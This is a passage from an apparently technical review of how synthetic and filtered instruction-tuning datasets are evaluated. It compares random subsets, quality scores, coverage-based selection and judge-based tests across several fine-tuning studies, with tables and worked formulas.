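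Much of this may reflect the form of the answers more than knowledge. PIQA, one of the science tests, offers two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama scored 11.4 after training on Dolly alone and between 4.8 and 11.9 with the synthetic science data. Scores so far below chance suggest that most responses contained no usable answer. The finance gains also support this explanation. Two of the agents wrote only 249 finance examples each, less than 2% of the mixture, yet Llama's finance score roughly doubled, to 29.3 and 30.3. With the 111,774 examples written by a DataFlow pipeline, it reached 31.4. A few hundred question-and-answer pairs can't teach much finance, so Llama may mainly have learned how to answer exam questions.

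Fine-tuning on the 17,059 finance examples from the agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 raised Llama's score by 13.8 points and lowered Qwen's by 15.9. Qwen already did well on the finance tests, so it had less to gain from fine-tuning. A builder who had tested the examples on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Liang and colleagues let the size of each dataset depend on the method that produced it, because people would use the methods that way. The datasets range from 249 to 352,663 examples. A builder can therefore use the results to choose a method, but they don't separate the effect of the examples' quality from the effect of their number. In the largest mixtures, Dolly made up only about 4% of the data, so the synthetic text may have weakened the effect of Dolly's examples as well as adding poor ones.

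Some of the smaller gains are also fragile. The best mathematics result on Qwen, 25.5, is 1.9 points above the baseline. The gain comes from the three shortest of the seven tests, where the model got about 13 more problems right out of roughly 160. Its scores fell on the four longer tests. The average still rose because it gives every test equal weight, so a handful of problems on short tests can outweigh thousands on longer ones.

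### How the final test shapes the verdict

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning models on a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the fine-tuned models did little or no better than the base models.

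The results on Natural Questions were the clearest. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

The imitation models had learned to sound like ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's outputs and 98% of those from the model trained on the most imitation data. Crowdworkers could easily miss errors in text with this tone, as other crowdworkers did in Hosking and colleagues' study.

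However, the exact-match factual test favoured a different style from the one the raters favoured. It counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one, and a model trained on conversations tends to reply in whole sentences. Phrasing may therefore explain part of the fall from 17 to 10. It may also explain part of the rise to 22, since the 6,000 examples imitate the test's format and their prompt asked for answers of just a few words.

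*Style over Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compares Arena-Hard, where a model judge decides the score, with 19 benchmarks that have known answers, and shows that their results can differ widely. The benchmarks are grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. All the models below started from Llama 3 8B, and every DPO run used UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
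|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Tülu mixture | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Earlier Tülu mixture, then DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat, then DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |
| Magpie | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |

Before DPO, Magpie ranked first on Arena-Hard and the Tülu mixture ranked last, but the Tülu mixture scored highest on the other three measures. DPO more than doubled Magpie's Arena-Hard score and made the model safer, but lowered its world knowledge. The change in instruction following was within the margin of error.

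To find out what affected the judge's scores, Feuer and colleagues altered the responses of the last model in the table and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making one important fact in each response wrong reduced the score by 13%. Shortening the responses reduced it by 63%, and making them sarcastic reduced it by 96%. The strongest judges of 2026 are much better at detecting wrong answers, so they would probably lower the score more for false facts. But a builder who uses a small, cheap judge for the final test could still choose a dataset for its tone.

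Feuer and colleagues also report that larger SFT datasets gave better results on all three of their measures, whereas Harada and colleagues found no consistent advantage for 20,000 examples over 1,000. These findings may not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Feuer and colleagues compared models trained on different published datasets, and the larger datasets may also be more varied. Harada and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the same sources, which isolates the effect of size better. However, they tested no more than 20,000 examples, so their results don't rule out a benefit from hundreds of thousands.

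### Small models, short runs and round-robin tests

A builder with twenty candidate datasets may have enough compute for only two or three full runs. Testing them all on a smaller model first would help if datasets rank in the same order on small and large models. The teacher experiment allows a rough check, because eleven of the teachers produced data for both Qwen2-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The Spearman correlation between the teachers' rankings on the two students, calculated from Xu and colleagues' scores, is 0.86.

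That is high enough to discard the weakest candidates, but the best teacher differed between the two students. The small student did best with answers from Gemma 2 9B. The large student scored 24.6 with those answers, compared with 30.3 with answers from its own best teacher, Qwen2.5 72B. Qwen2.5 72B was the small student's second-best teacher, so a builder who kept the top three for a full test would have found it. Related models were so alike in Harada and colleagues' study that a small model from the same family as the target is probably the safer choice.

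Short runs save even more time. Harada and colleagues needed only about half an hour to train a model on 1,000 examples. Such a run can show whether the model has learned a usable answer format from the data, but it can't reveal repetition in the full dataset. Suppose one dataset has 100,000 different examples and another has 10,000 examples copied ten times each. A random 1,000 from the second will contain about 950 different examples, so the two datasets look almost equally varied in a short run, even though the first has ten times as many different examples.

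Another problem is the lack of a trusted test, especially in languages with little human-labelled data. *RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2026) has the candidate generators test each other. The method trains a small model *m<sub>i</sub>* on the data *D<sub>i</sub>* from one generator, measures its performance *F* on the data from each of the others, and averages:

$$\text{RoSE}(i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} F(m_i, D_j)$$

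Here is an invented case with three generators:

| Small model trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from A | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Data from B | 0.84 | – | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Data from C | 0.66 | 0.64 | – | 0.65 |

The builder would choose generator B. Cegin and colleagues tried the method with six generators in eleven languages and compared its choices with results on human-labelled tests. On average, its choices came within 0.76 percentage points of the best generator, and it was the only measure they tried that correlated positively with the test results.

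The method favours generators that agree with each other, so it can fail when they share a mistake. If A and B both label sarcastic praise as positive and C labels it correctly, A and B will agree and C will come last. The experiments also covered only classification (sentiment, topic and intent), and the method has no published test on instruction data. A program can check whether two labels match, but two good answers to an open question may share few words. A builder could instead measure the small model's loss on the other generators' answers, but that would favour whichever generator writes most like the rest.

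### Testing one part of a mixture

Most open models are trained on a mixture of datasets, so a builder also needs to know what each one contributes. The usual test is to leave one out and train again, as Harada and colleagues did with three of their models, using nine of the ten datasets at a time. This can undervalue datasets that overlap. Suppose each of two mathematics datasets adds six points alone, but the two together add only seven. Removing one lowers the score by a single point, so each looks dispensable, but removing both lowers it by seven. A builder should therefore remove related datasets as a group as well as one by one.

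Comparing finished models cannot answer this question, because the base model, the settings and every part of the data may all differ. Olmo 3 is more useful because its datasets and intermediate checkpoints are public. Anyone with enough computing power can start from the checkpoint before a given stage, change one part of the data and repeat that stage. The developers also repeated runs with different settings, which lowers the risk that one poorly chosen setting made good data look bad.

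## Whether quality scores predict fine-tuning results

There are two ways to test whether a quality score predicts fine-tuning results. The first is to fine-tune one model on a dataset's top-ranked examples and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare the models. The second is to score several whole datasets, fine-tune a model on each, and check whether higher-scoring datasets produce better models. A score can pass one test and fail the other. For example, it might rank a medical dataset above a legal one for a medical exam but not distinguish the most useful medical examples from the rest.

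### Random subsets as a baseline

Early papers on data selection usually compared a model trained on the selected subset with one trained on the full dataset. A better result from the selected subset doesn't show that the score works, because a random subset may also beat the full dataset, as one did with Llama in Fu and colleagues' experiments.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods with random selection on two large pools. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, with about a million mostly synthetic examples, and about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat. Two of the methods, IFD and LESS (by a different Xia), were described earlier. SelectIT has a model rate each example and measures the uncertainty in its rating. Cross-entropy selection takes the examples with the highest loss. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the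 examples least like those already chosen. ZIP selects a subset that compresses poorly, which means it contains little repetition.

Each method selected 10,000 examples. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, and the random row gives the mean and range of five separate draws.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | OpenHermes, Llama-3-8B | WildChat, Qwen2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
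| Random | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Full dataset | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

No method consistently beat random selection by more than one point. ZIP came closest, with gains of 0.7, 1.3 and 1.2 points and a loss of 0.1.

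These results are stronger evidence that some scores do harm than that no score helps. The random draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points and each method has only one run, so a one-point gain in any column could be chance. Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random, but their test seems to pool scores from different benchmarks, which range from about 30 to over 80. If so, it would not detect a method that gained one point on every benchmark. The losses of four to five points for IFD and cross-entropy on OpenHermes with Llama are much too large to be chance.

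LESS was at a disadvantage because it needs examples of a target task, and the team gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool instead. They also left out methods that rely on an outside judge because they considered them too expensive at this scale.

The team then grouped the OpenHermes examples into clusters and took the top-scoring examples from each. This raised the average in six of eight cases, by almost five points for cross-entropy on Llama. The team concludes that diversity matters more than quality. But none of the eight averages reached the random mean, so clustering mainly reduced the loss from selecting by score. Taking the longest examples from each cluster worked better, beating the random mean by 3.2 and 2.2 points on Llama, but it made little difference on Qwen.

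### Results that change with the test and the budget

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B in more than 60 configurations that combined four source datasets, subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and four selection methods. Two methods, ChatGPT's grades (as in AlpaGasus) and DEITA, were based on judges. The other two were IFD and choosing the longest responses.

On AlpacaEval, only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the subset grew from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. The rankings of other methods changed with subset size. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller size would have led a builder to choose the worst method for the larger one.

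The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Across the selected subsets, AlpacaEval win rates and IFEval accuracy were only weakly related when the subsets had 1,000 examples, and the relationship was close to negative when they had 10,000. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows the instruction, training on the full dataset beat every subset. Random selection came last on MMLU, but MMLU hardly distinguishes these models, since the scores for twelve selected subsets of 1,000 examples all fall between 34.3 and 35.4.

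The scores do help identify useful examples, though. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets only from examples that none of the methods had chosen, and these subsets did worse than everything else in most of their evaluations. An ordinary random sample includes some examples the methods would choose and many they would not, and that mixture is apparently hard to beat.

Training only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning, did not help to identify the best method. The resulting models' IFEval scores had no visible relationship to those from full fine-tuning, as one would expect if most of the differences between subsets were noise.

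### What scoring costs

Selection is supposed to save computation, but scoring the pool can cost more than training on all of it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost of each at cloud rental prices:

| Dataset | Examples | ChatGPT grades | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | $4 | $10 | $32 | $5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | $13 | $34 | $111 | $16 |
| FLAN sample | 88,000 | $21 | $57 | $188 | $29 |
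| Evol-Instruct | 200,000 | $50 | $130 | $427 | $216 |

Scoring the data with IFD cost more than training on all of it for each of the four datasets, and scoring with DEITA cost more for three. Grading with ChatGPT always cost less than full training, but the builder still has to pay for training on the selected subset.

The IFD figures depend heavily on the software. They are based on taking 15 minutes to compute the losses for 1,000 examples, whereas *Superfiltering* scored all of Alpaca with GPT-2 in under 15 minutes. Builders also need to score the data only once and can reuse the scores for later models.

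Reading a token takes about 2 floating-point operations per model parameter and training on it takes about 6, so three passes of training take about 18. Scoring a pool once with the model being fine-tuned therefore takes as much computation as training on an extra ninth of the pool. A builder who selects the top 10% by score could have trained on a random 21% with the same computation. A fair test would compare those two subsets, but most papers compare subsets of equal size.

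### Coverage instead of difficulty

Random subsets have the clear advantage of resembling the pool they come from. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested whether this explains why random subsets do well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three question-answering datasets, selecting from 1% to 75% of each at random or by one of five difficulty scores. The scores were perplexity, the model's confidence in the correct answer during training, how much that confidence varied, how much the gradients varied, and how much the question helped the model predict the answer. Random selection was usually competitive and often the best.

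To measure coverage, the researchers embed every example with the model they are about to train and sort the embeddings into *k* clusters. *P<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the full dataset in cluster *j*, and *Q<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the subset in that cluster. They compare the two with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \frac{P_j + Q_j}{2}$$

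The divergence is zero when the subset has the same mixture as the full dataset. Suppose a dataset is 50% chat, 30% mathematics and 20% code. A random subset with shares of 48%, 31% and 21% has a divergence of 0.0002. A subset chosen using a score that favours chat, with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, has a divergence of 0.054. Because the divergence depends on *k*, the researchers average it over many values of *k*.

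Randomly selected subsets diverged least from the full dataset for every dataset, model and subset size. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so models trained on subsets that diverged more tended to be less accurate.

Some of that correlation probably comes from subset size. A subset containing 75% of the data necessarily resembles the full dataset, and it also gives better results because it is larger. Comparing methods at one fixed size would control for this. Pandia and colleagues say they have not established a causal link.

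They also used the idea to build a selection method that divides the data into as many clusters as examples wanted and picks one example at random from each. It did about as well as random selection on the three question-answering datasets. This fits their explanation, since a random sample of a single task already covers that task well.

The method helped more on a varied pool of 50,000 examples sampled from the Tülu 3 SFT data. The table gives averages over MMLU, BBH (a set of hard reasoning problems) and HumanEval (a programming test), calculated from the paper's results for OLMo 2 7B. The model trained on all 50,000 examples averaged 52.2.

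| Selection | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| Variance of gradients | 45.7 | 46.7 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Low confidence | 40.9 | 46.1 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Variable confidence | 28.0 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 46.8 |
| High perplexity | 26.5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Coverage beat random selection at four of the five subset sizes, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, and lost at 5%. Much of the difference comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, so this result for one model is promising but not settled. The failures at 1% are clearer. Fine-tuned on the 500 examples with the highest perplexity, the model scored 11.5 on BBH and 6.5 on HumanEval, compared with 47.4 and 30.8 for a random 500.

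The gain probably comes partly from removing near-copies. The method keeps one example from each cluster of near-copies, whatever its size, whereas random sampling would keep many from a large cluster.

The main experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token matched. These experiments provide little evidence about long responses, whose quality can vary much more between examples. The Tülu 3 test is closer to ordinary instruction data, but it also used benchmarks with known answers and included no model judge's grades or reward scores. The study is therefore evidence against selecting examples by difficulty but not against selecting them by quality.

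### Ranking whole datasets before training

The second test is more useful to someone choosing between published datasets. In the quality-evaluation part of DataPrep-Bench, Liang and colleagues collected 8 to 14 public datasets for each of six subjects and fine-tuned three base models on each dataset. They also computed 18 metrics before training and calculated how closely these followed the benchmark results. For metrics that score single examples, they averaged the scores across each dataset.

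Their own metric, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS), does not judge quality at all. It measures how closely a candidate dataset resembles a trusted dataset on the same subject, which they call the proxy. For medicine the proxy is ReasonMed, a collection of 370,000 medical reasoning examples. An embedding model represents 5,000 examples from each dataset, and a kernel κ gives each pair of embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1:

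$$\kappa(x, y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

With *X* for the candidate and *Y* for the proxy, the score is the negative of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{DAS}(X) = -\sqrt{\overline{\kappa}(X,X) + \overline{\kappa}(Y,Y) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(X,Y)}$$

Here κ̄ is the average similarity over all pairs. Suppose examples have an average similarity of 0.80 within the candidate, 0.84 within the proxy and 0.78 between the two. The expression under the root is then 0.08 and the score is −0.28. If the similarity between the datasets were 0.81 instead, the score would rise to −0.14. A score of zero would mean that the two datasets were indistinguishable by their embeddings.

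The idea comes from a theorem that limits a model's error on new data to the sum of its error on the training data, the distance between the two sets of data, and some further terms. Nothing guarantees that those further terms are small for a language model, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The table gives the absolute value of each average correlation over the three base models. The last row gives the absolute value that a single correlation needs for p < 0.05.

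| Metric | General | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Reward model | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| DEITA quality | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| QuRating, required expertise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Superfiltering | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
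| Datasets compared | 14 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Needed for p < 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

DAS had the strongest or joint-strongest correlation with fine-tuning results in four subjects. Reward-model scores correlated fairly closely with results on general and mathematics data but not elsewhere. Perplexity correlated moderately with results in every subject. Correlations for the two judge-based scores, DEITA's and QuRating's, varied widely. Superfiltering had its strongest correlation in finance, where most other metrics had almost none.

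Liang and colleagues warn that several metrics change direction, so that higher scores go with worse results. A high number in the table therefore doesn't always mean that the score would have helped. For example, they say QuRating's expertise score fails in medicine, but the correlation there has a magnitude of 0.65, which suggests that it was in the wrong direction.

The sign of the correlation can also differ between base models. For DEITA's quality score in law, the three correlations have absolute values of 0.46, 0.59 and 0.24 but average only 0.04, so the one for Llama must have had the opposite sign to the other two. Selecting legal data by this score would have given better data for one model and worse data for another. DAS has a similar conflict in finance.

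### How much eight datasets can show

The number of datasets limits how far any of these correlations can be trusted. The usual test for a correlation *r* from *n* datasets computes

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With eight datasets, a correlation (*r*) must exceed about 0.71 to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, and with 14 it must exceed about 0.53. Even a strong correlation is imprecise with so few datasets. An *r* of 0.77 from eight datasets has a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.96.

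Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. Eighteen metrics, six subjects and three base models make 324 correlations, and about 16 of them would reach p < 0.05 even if no metric had any predictive value. The strongest DAS correlations, 0.93 with Llama's results and 0.94 with Mistral's in mathematics, are far higher than chance would produce.

A bigger doubt is whether DAS detects anything beyond a dataset's subject. Medicine, finance and law each have eight candidate datasets, of which only one is on the subject and seven are general collections such as UltraChat and WizardLM. If the medical dataset is closest to the medical proxy and also gives the best results, that single point can create a high correlation even if DAS ranks the other seven at random. A builder could have picked the same dataset by its title. Mathematics is a somewhat better test because three of its ten candidates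 are mathematics datasets, but researchers would need many candidates on one subject to show that DAS can choose between similar datasets.

DAS also inherits the faults of its proxy and, like DS², can miss wrong answers because they hardly change an embedding.

### Response ratio

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested scores by dividing the whole ranking into three parts with equal numbers of tokens and training a model on each, instead of comparing the top of the ranking with a random subset. If a score is useful, results should improve from the lowest part to the highest.

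One study tested four measures: total length, similarity in meaning between prompt and response, rarity of the response's words, and response ratio, which is the response's length divided by the prompt's. The tests covered two base models and two datasets, for a total of 48 training runs. The response ratio gave the most consistent results. Models trained on examples with the highest ratios had clearly lower perplexity on held-out examples. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded each model's answers, 100 at a time, but the models' grades mostly overlapped.

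Similarity between prompt and response also looked useful on one dataset. To test whether it mattered independently of response ratio, Necula and colleagues removed the examples with the highest response ratios from the other dataset, FLAN, and ranked the rest by similarity again. The middle third, which had been the best, lost its advantage. Removing the examples with the highest similarity hardly changed the results for response ratio, so the ratio seems to be the more basic measure.

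The way the data was divided explains much of this result. In FLAN's top third, the median prompt is 44 tokens and the median response about 25, compared with 114 and 3 in the lower two thirds. By these medians, responses make up about 36% of the tokens in the top third and 3% in the rest. The model learns mainly from response tokens, so the same token budget gave it roughly 14 times as much to learn from in the top third.

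The finding may not carry over to synthetic instruction data. Natural Instructions and FLAN are not mainly synthetic, and consist mostly of older language tasks, many with one-word answers. In a dataset such as Magpie, where nearly every response is already long, ranking by response ratio would favour short questions with very long answers. Every result also comes from a single random seed, and the runs used only a tenth of each training set. Still, when a dataset has many one-word answers, it makes sense to count response tokens before comparing it with others of equal size.

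### Gains for a known task

Selection looks much better when the builder knows what the model is for. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested this with a method called RDS+. It takes a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the target task and finds the training examples most like them:

1. The model that the builder plans to train reads each example, and RDS+ averages its internal representations over the tokens, weighted by position.
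2. It computes the cosine similarity between every training example and every target example.
3. It goes round the target examples in turn, each time adding the most similar training example not yet taken for that target, until the subset is full.

The team selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks, first from a pool of 200,000 and then from 5.8 million, and trained Llama 2 7B on each subset. The middle columns show results for four of the seven tasks using the larger pool.

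| Selection | Average, small pool | MMLU | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average, large pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal shares per source | 42.2 | 45.3 | 16.5 | 78.0 | 29.0 | 41.1 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 44.6 | 6.1 | 74.4 | 2.5 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 41.9 | 13.0 | 46.6 | 44.6 | 35.8 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 47.5 | 33.9 | 88.5 | 53.5 | 50.5 |

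RDS+ beat ordinary random selection by 5.5 points with the small pool and 9.8 with the large one. It nearly doubled the GSM8K score but hardly changed the score on MMLU, which covers so many subjects that no narrow set of examples can help much.

A larger pool helps RDS+ because it contains closer matches to the target, but it can hurt methods that select examples with extreme scores. Suppose 1% of each pool is garbled text that always gets the highest perplexity. Of 10,000 examples selected from the small pool, 2,000 would be garbled. The large pool would contain 58,000 garbled examples, enough to fill the whole subset. This may be why the perplexity and IFD averages fell as the pool grew, and why methods that worked on Alpaca failed on OpenHermes.

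The team also used RDS+ to select one set of 326,000 examples for all seven tasks, and the resulting model beat Tülu 2, which was trained on a hand-assembled mixture of the same size. When selecting hundreds of thousands of examples or more, RDS+ beat random selection by about two points on average while using less total computation. Scoring the pool takes a fixed amount of computation, so it makes up a smaller share of the total as the training run grows.

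Later papers report similar results. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) presents a method that beat RDS+ by about 1.4 to 1.5 points. Models trained on the examples it selected, 5% or less of a pool of two million, also scored slightly higher than models trained on the whole pool. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) describes DataMaster, an agent that chooses a selection method based on the builder's goal and the data pool. It beat random selection by 3.5 to 9.9 points in all 18 single-subject settings and cost about $4 per task in model fees.

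### Gains from judged subsets and faulty pools

Selecting data by a judge's grades can help even without a known target, though the gains are smaller. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, followed AlpaGasus in selecting subsets by ChatGPT's grades, then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers. As in the IFD papers, a winning score of 1 means two models are level. Selection by grades beat random selection in four of five settings, with scores across the five from 0.98 to 1.16. Selecting the longest responses beat random selection in all five, with scores from 1.14 to 1.46.

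On seven benchmarks with known answers, the model fine-tuned on the Alpaca examples that ChatGPT graded highest averaged 48.1, and the model fine-tuned on a random subset averaged 47.9. Selecting by ChatGPT's grades therefore mostly improved GPT-4's ratings of the model's answers. The model fine-tuned on the longest responses averaged 49.9, so its success isn't due only to a judge's bias toward long answers.

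Pools with more faulty examples leave more room for improvement through selection. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools, and its gains over the full pool were largest for the noisier pools. On one of these, the subset beat the full pool by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.3 with Qwen 2.5. But the method's lead over the best competing selection method was typically only 1–3% of the score, so other ways of shrinking the pool must have provided much of the same benefit.

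### Conditions that could reconcile the findings

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. In Ivison and colleagues' table, the model trained on data selected by IFD scored 44.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.1 for the model trained on a random subset. On SQuAD, it scored only 46.6, compared with 83.6 for the random subset. SQuAD answers are short and taken from a passage, while IFD tends to select open-ended writing. The papers that introduced IFD relied mainly on judges' comparisons of open-ended answers, and Xia and colleagues used only benchmarks with checkable answers, so both could be right about IFD.

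The benefit of filtering by score also depends on the quality of the pool. As the earlier filtering example showed, the same judge helps much less when most examples are already sound. Any filter can also distort the mix of tasks, as AlpaGasus did with Alpaca's coding examples. The gain in quality may outweigh that harm in a faulty pool, but it may not in a cleaner one. Most of the original successes came from Alpaca, which had many faulty answers. OpenHermes and Tülu 3 are newer collections whose developers had already done some selection.

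How much a quality score can help also depends on the size of the subset it selects. A random 5% of a pool contains only about 5% of its best examples, so a good score could in principle select a much better subset. Any two subsets that each contain 75% of a pool share at least two thirds of their examples, so even a perfect score can't select one very different from a random subset of that size. Small subsets also carry the greatest risk, because a bad score can fill them with a single kind of example.

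A quality score might work best when something else preserves the mix of data, as the builders of UltraMix found with preference pairs. The evidence for supervised fine-tuning data is divided. In Pandia and colleagues' tests, choosing the highest-perplexity examples within each cluster was no better than choosing at random, and it hurt results at small sizes. But perplexity measures difficulty, and a judge's grade might add more.

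Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, combined DEITA's quality scores with coverage. A small network turns each example's embedding into a set of concepts, both broad and narrow, and the method selects examples to maximise

$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \phi\Big(\sum_{i \in S} q_i\, z_{ic}\Big)$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is a weight based on the quality score of example *i* and *z<sub>ic</sub>* is how strongly it expresses concept *c*. The function φ rises more and more slowly. If it were a square root, the first example of a concept would add 1, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.16, so a good example of a neglected concept can beat an excellent one of a common concept. The team also had to limit how many examples of each length the method could take, because DEITA's scorer favoured short ones.

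With 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3, this method beat both random selection and the full dataset on Qwen3 models of three sizes. Its lead over other selection methods was larger on judge-scored tests than on tests with known answers, so some of the gain may come from style. The result is still the best evidence so far that a quality score can help on a large, varied and fairly clean pool.

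Researchers could separate the effect of the score from the effect of clustering by training on four subsets of equal size: random, random within clusters, top-scoring, and top-scoring within clusters. With three runs of each and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, the standard error for the effect of the score would be about 0.46 points. These twelve runs would be enough to detect a gain of about 1.5 points fairly reliably, but not the half-point gains that many selection papers report.
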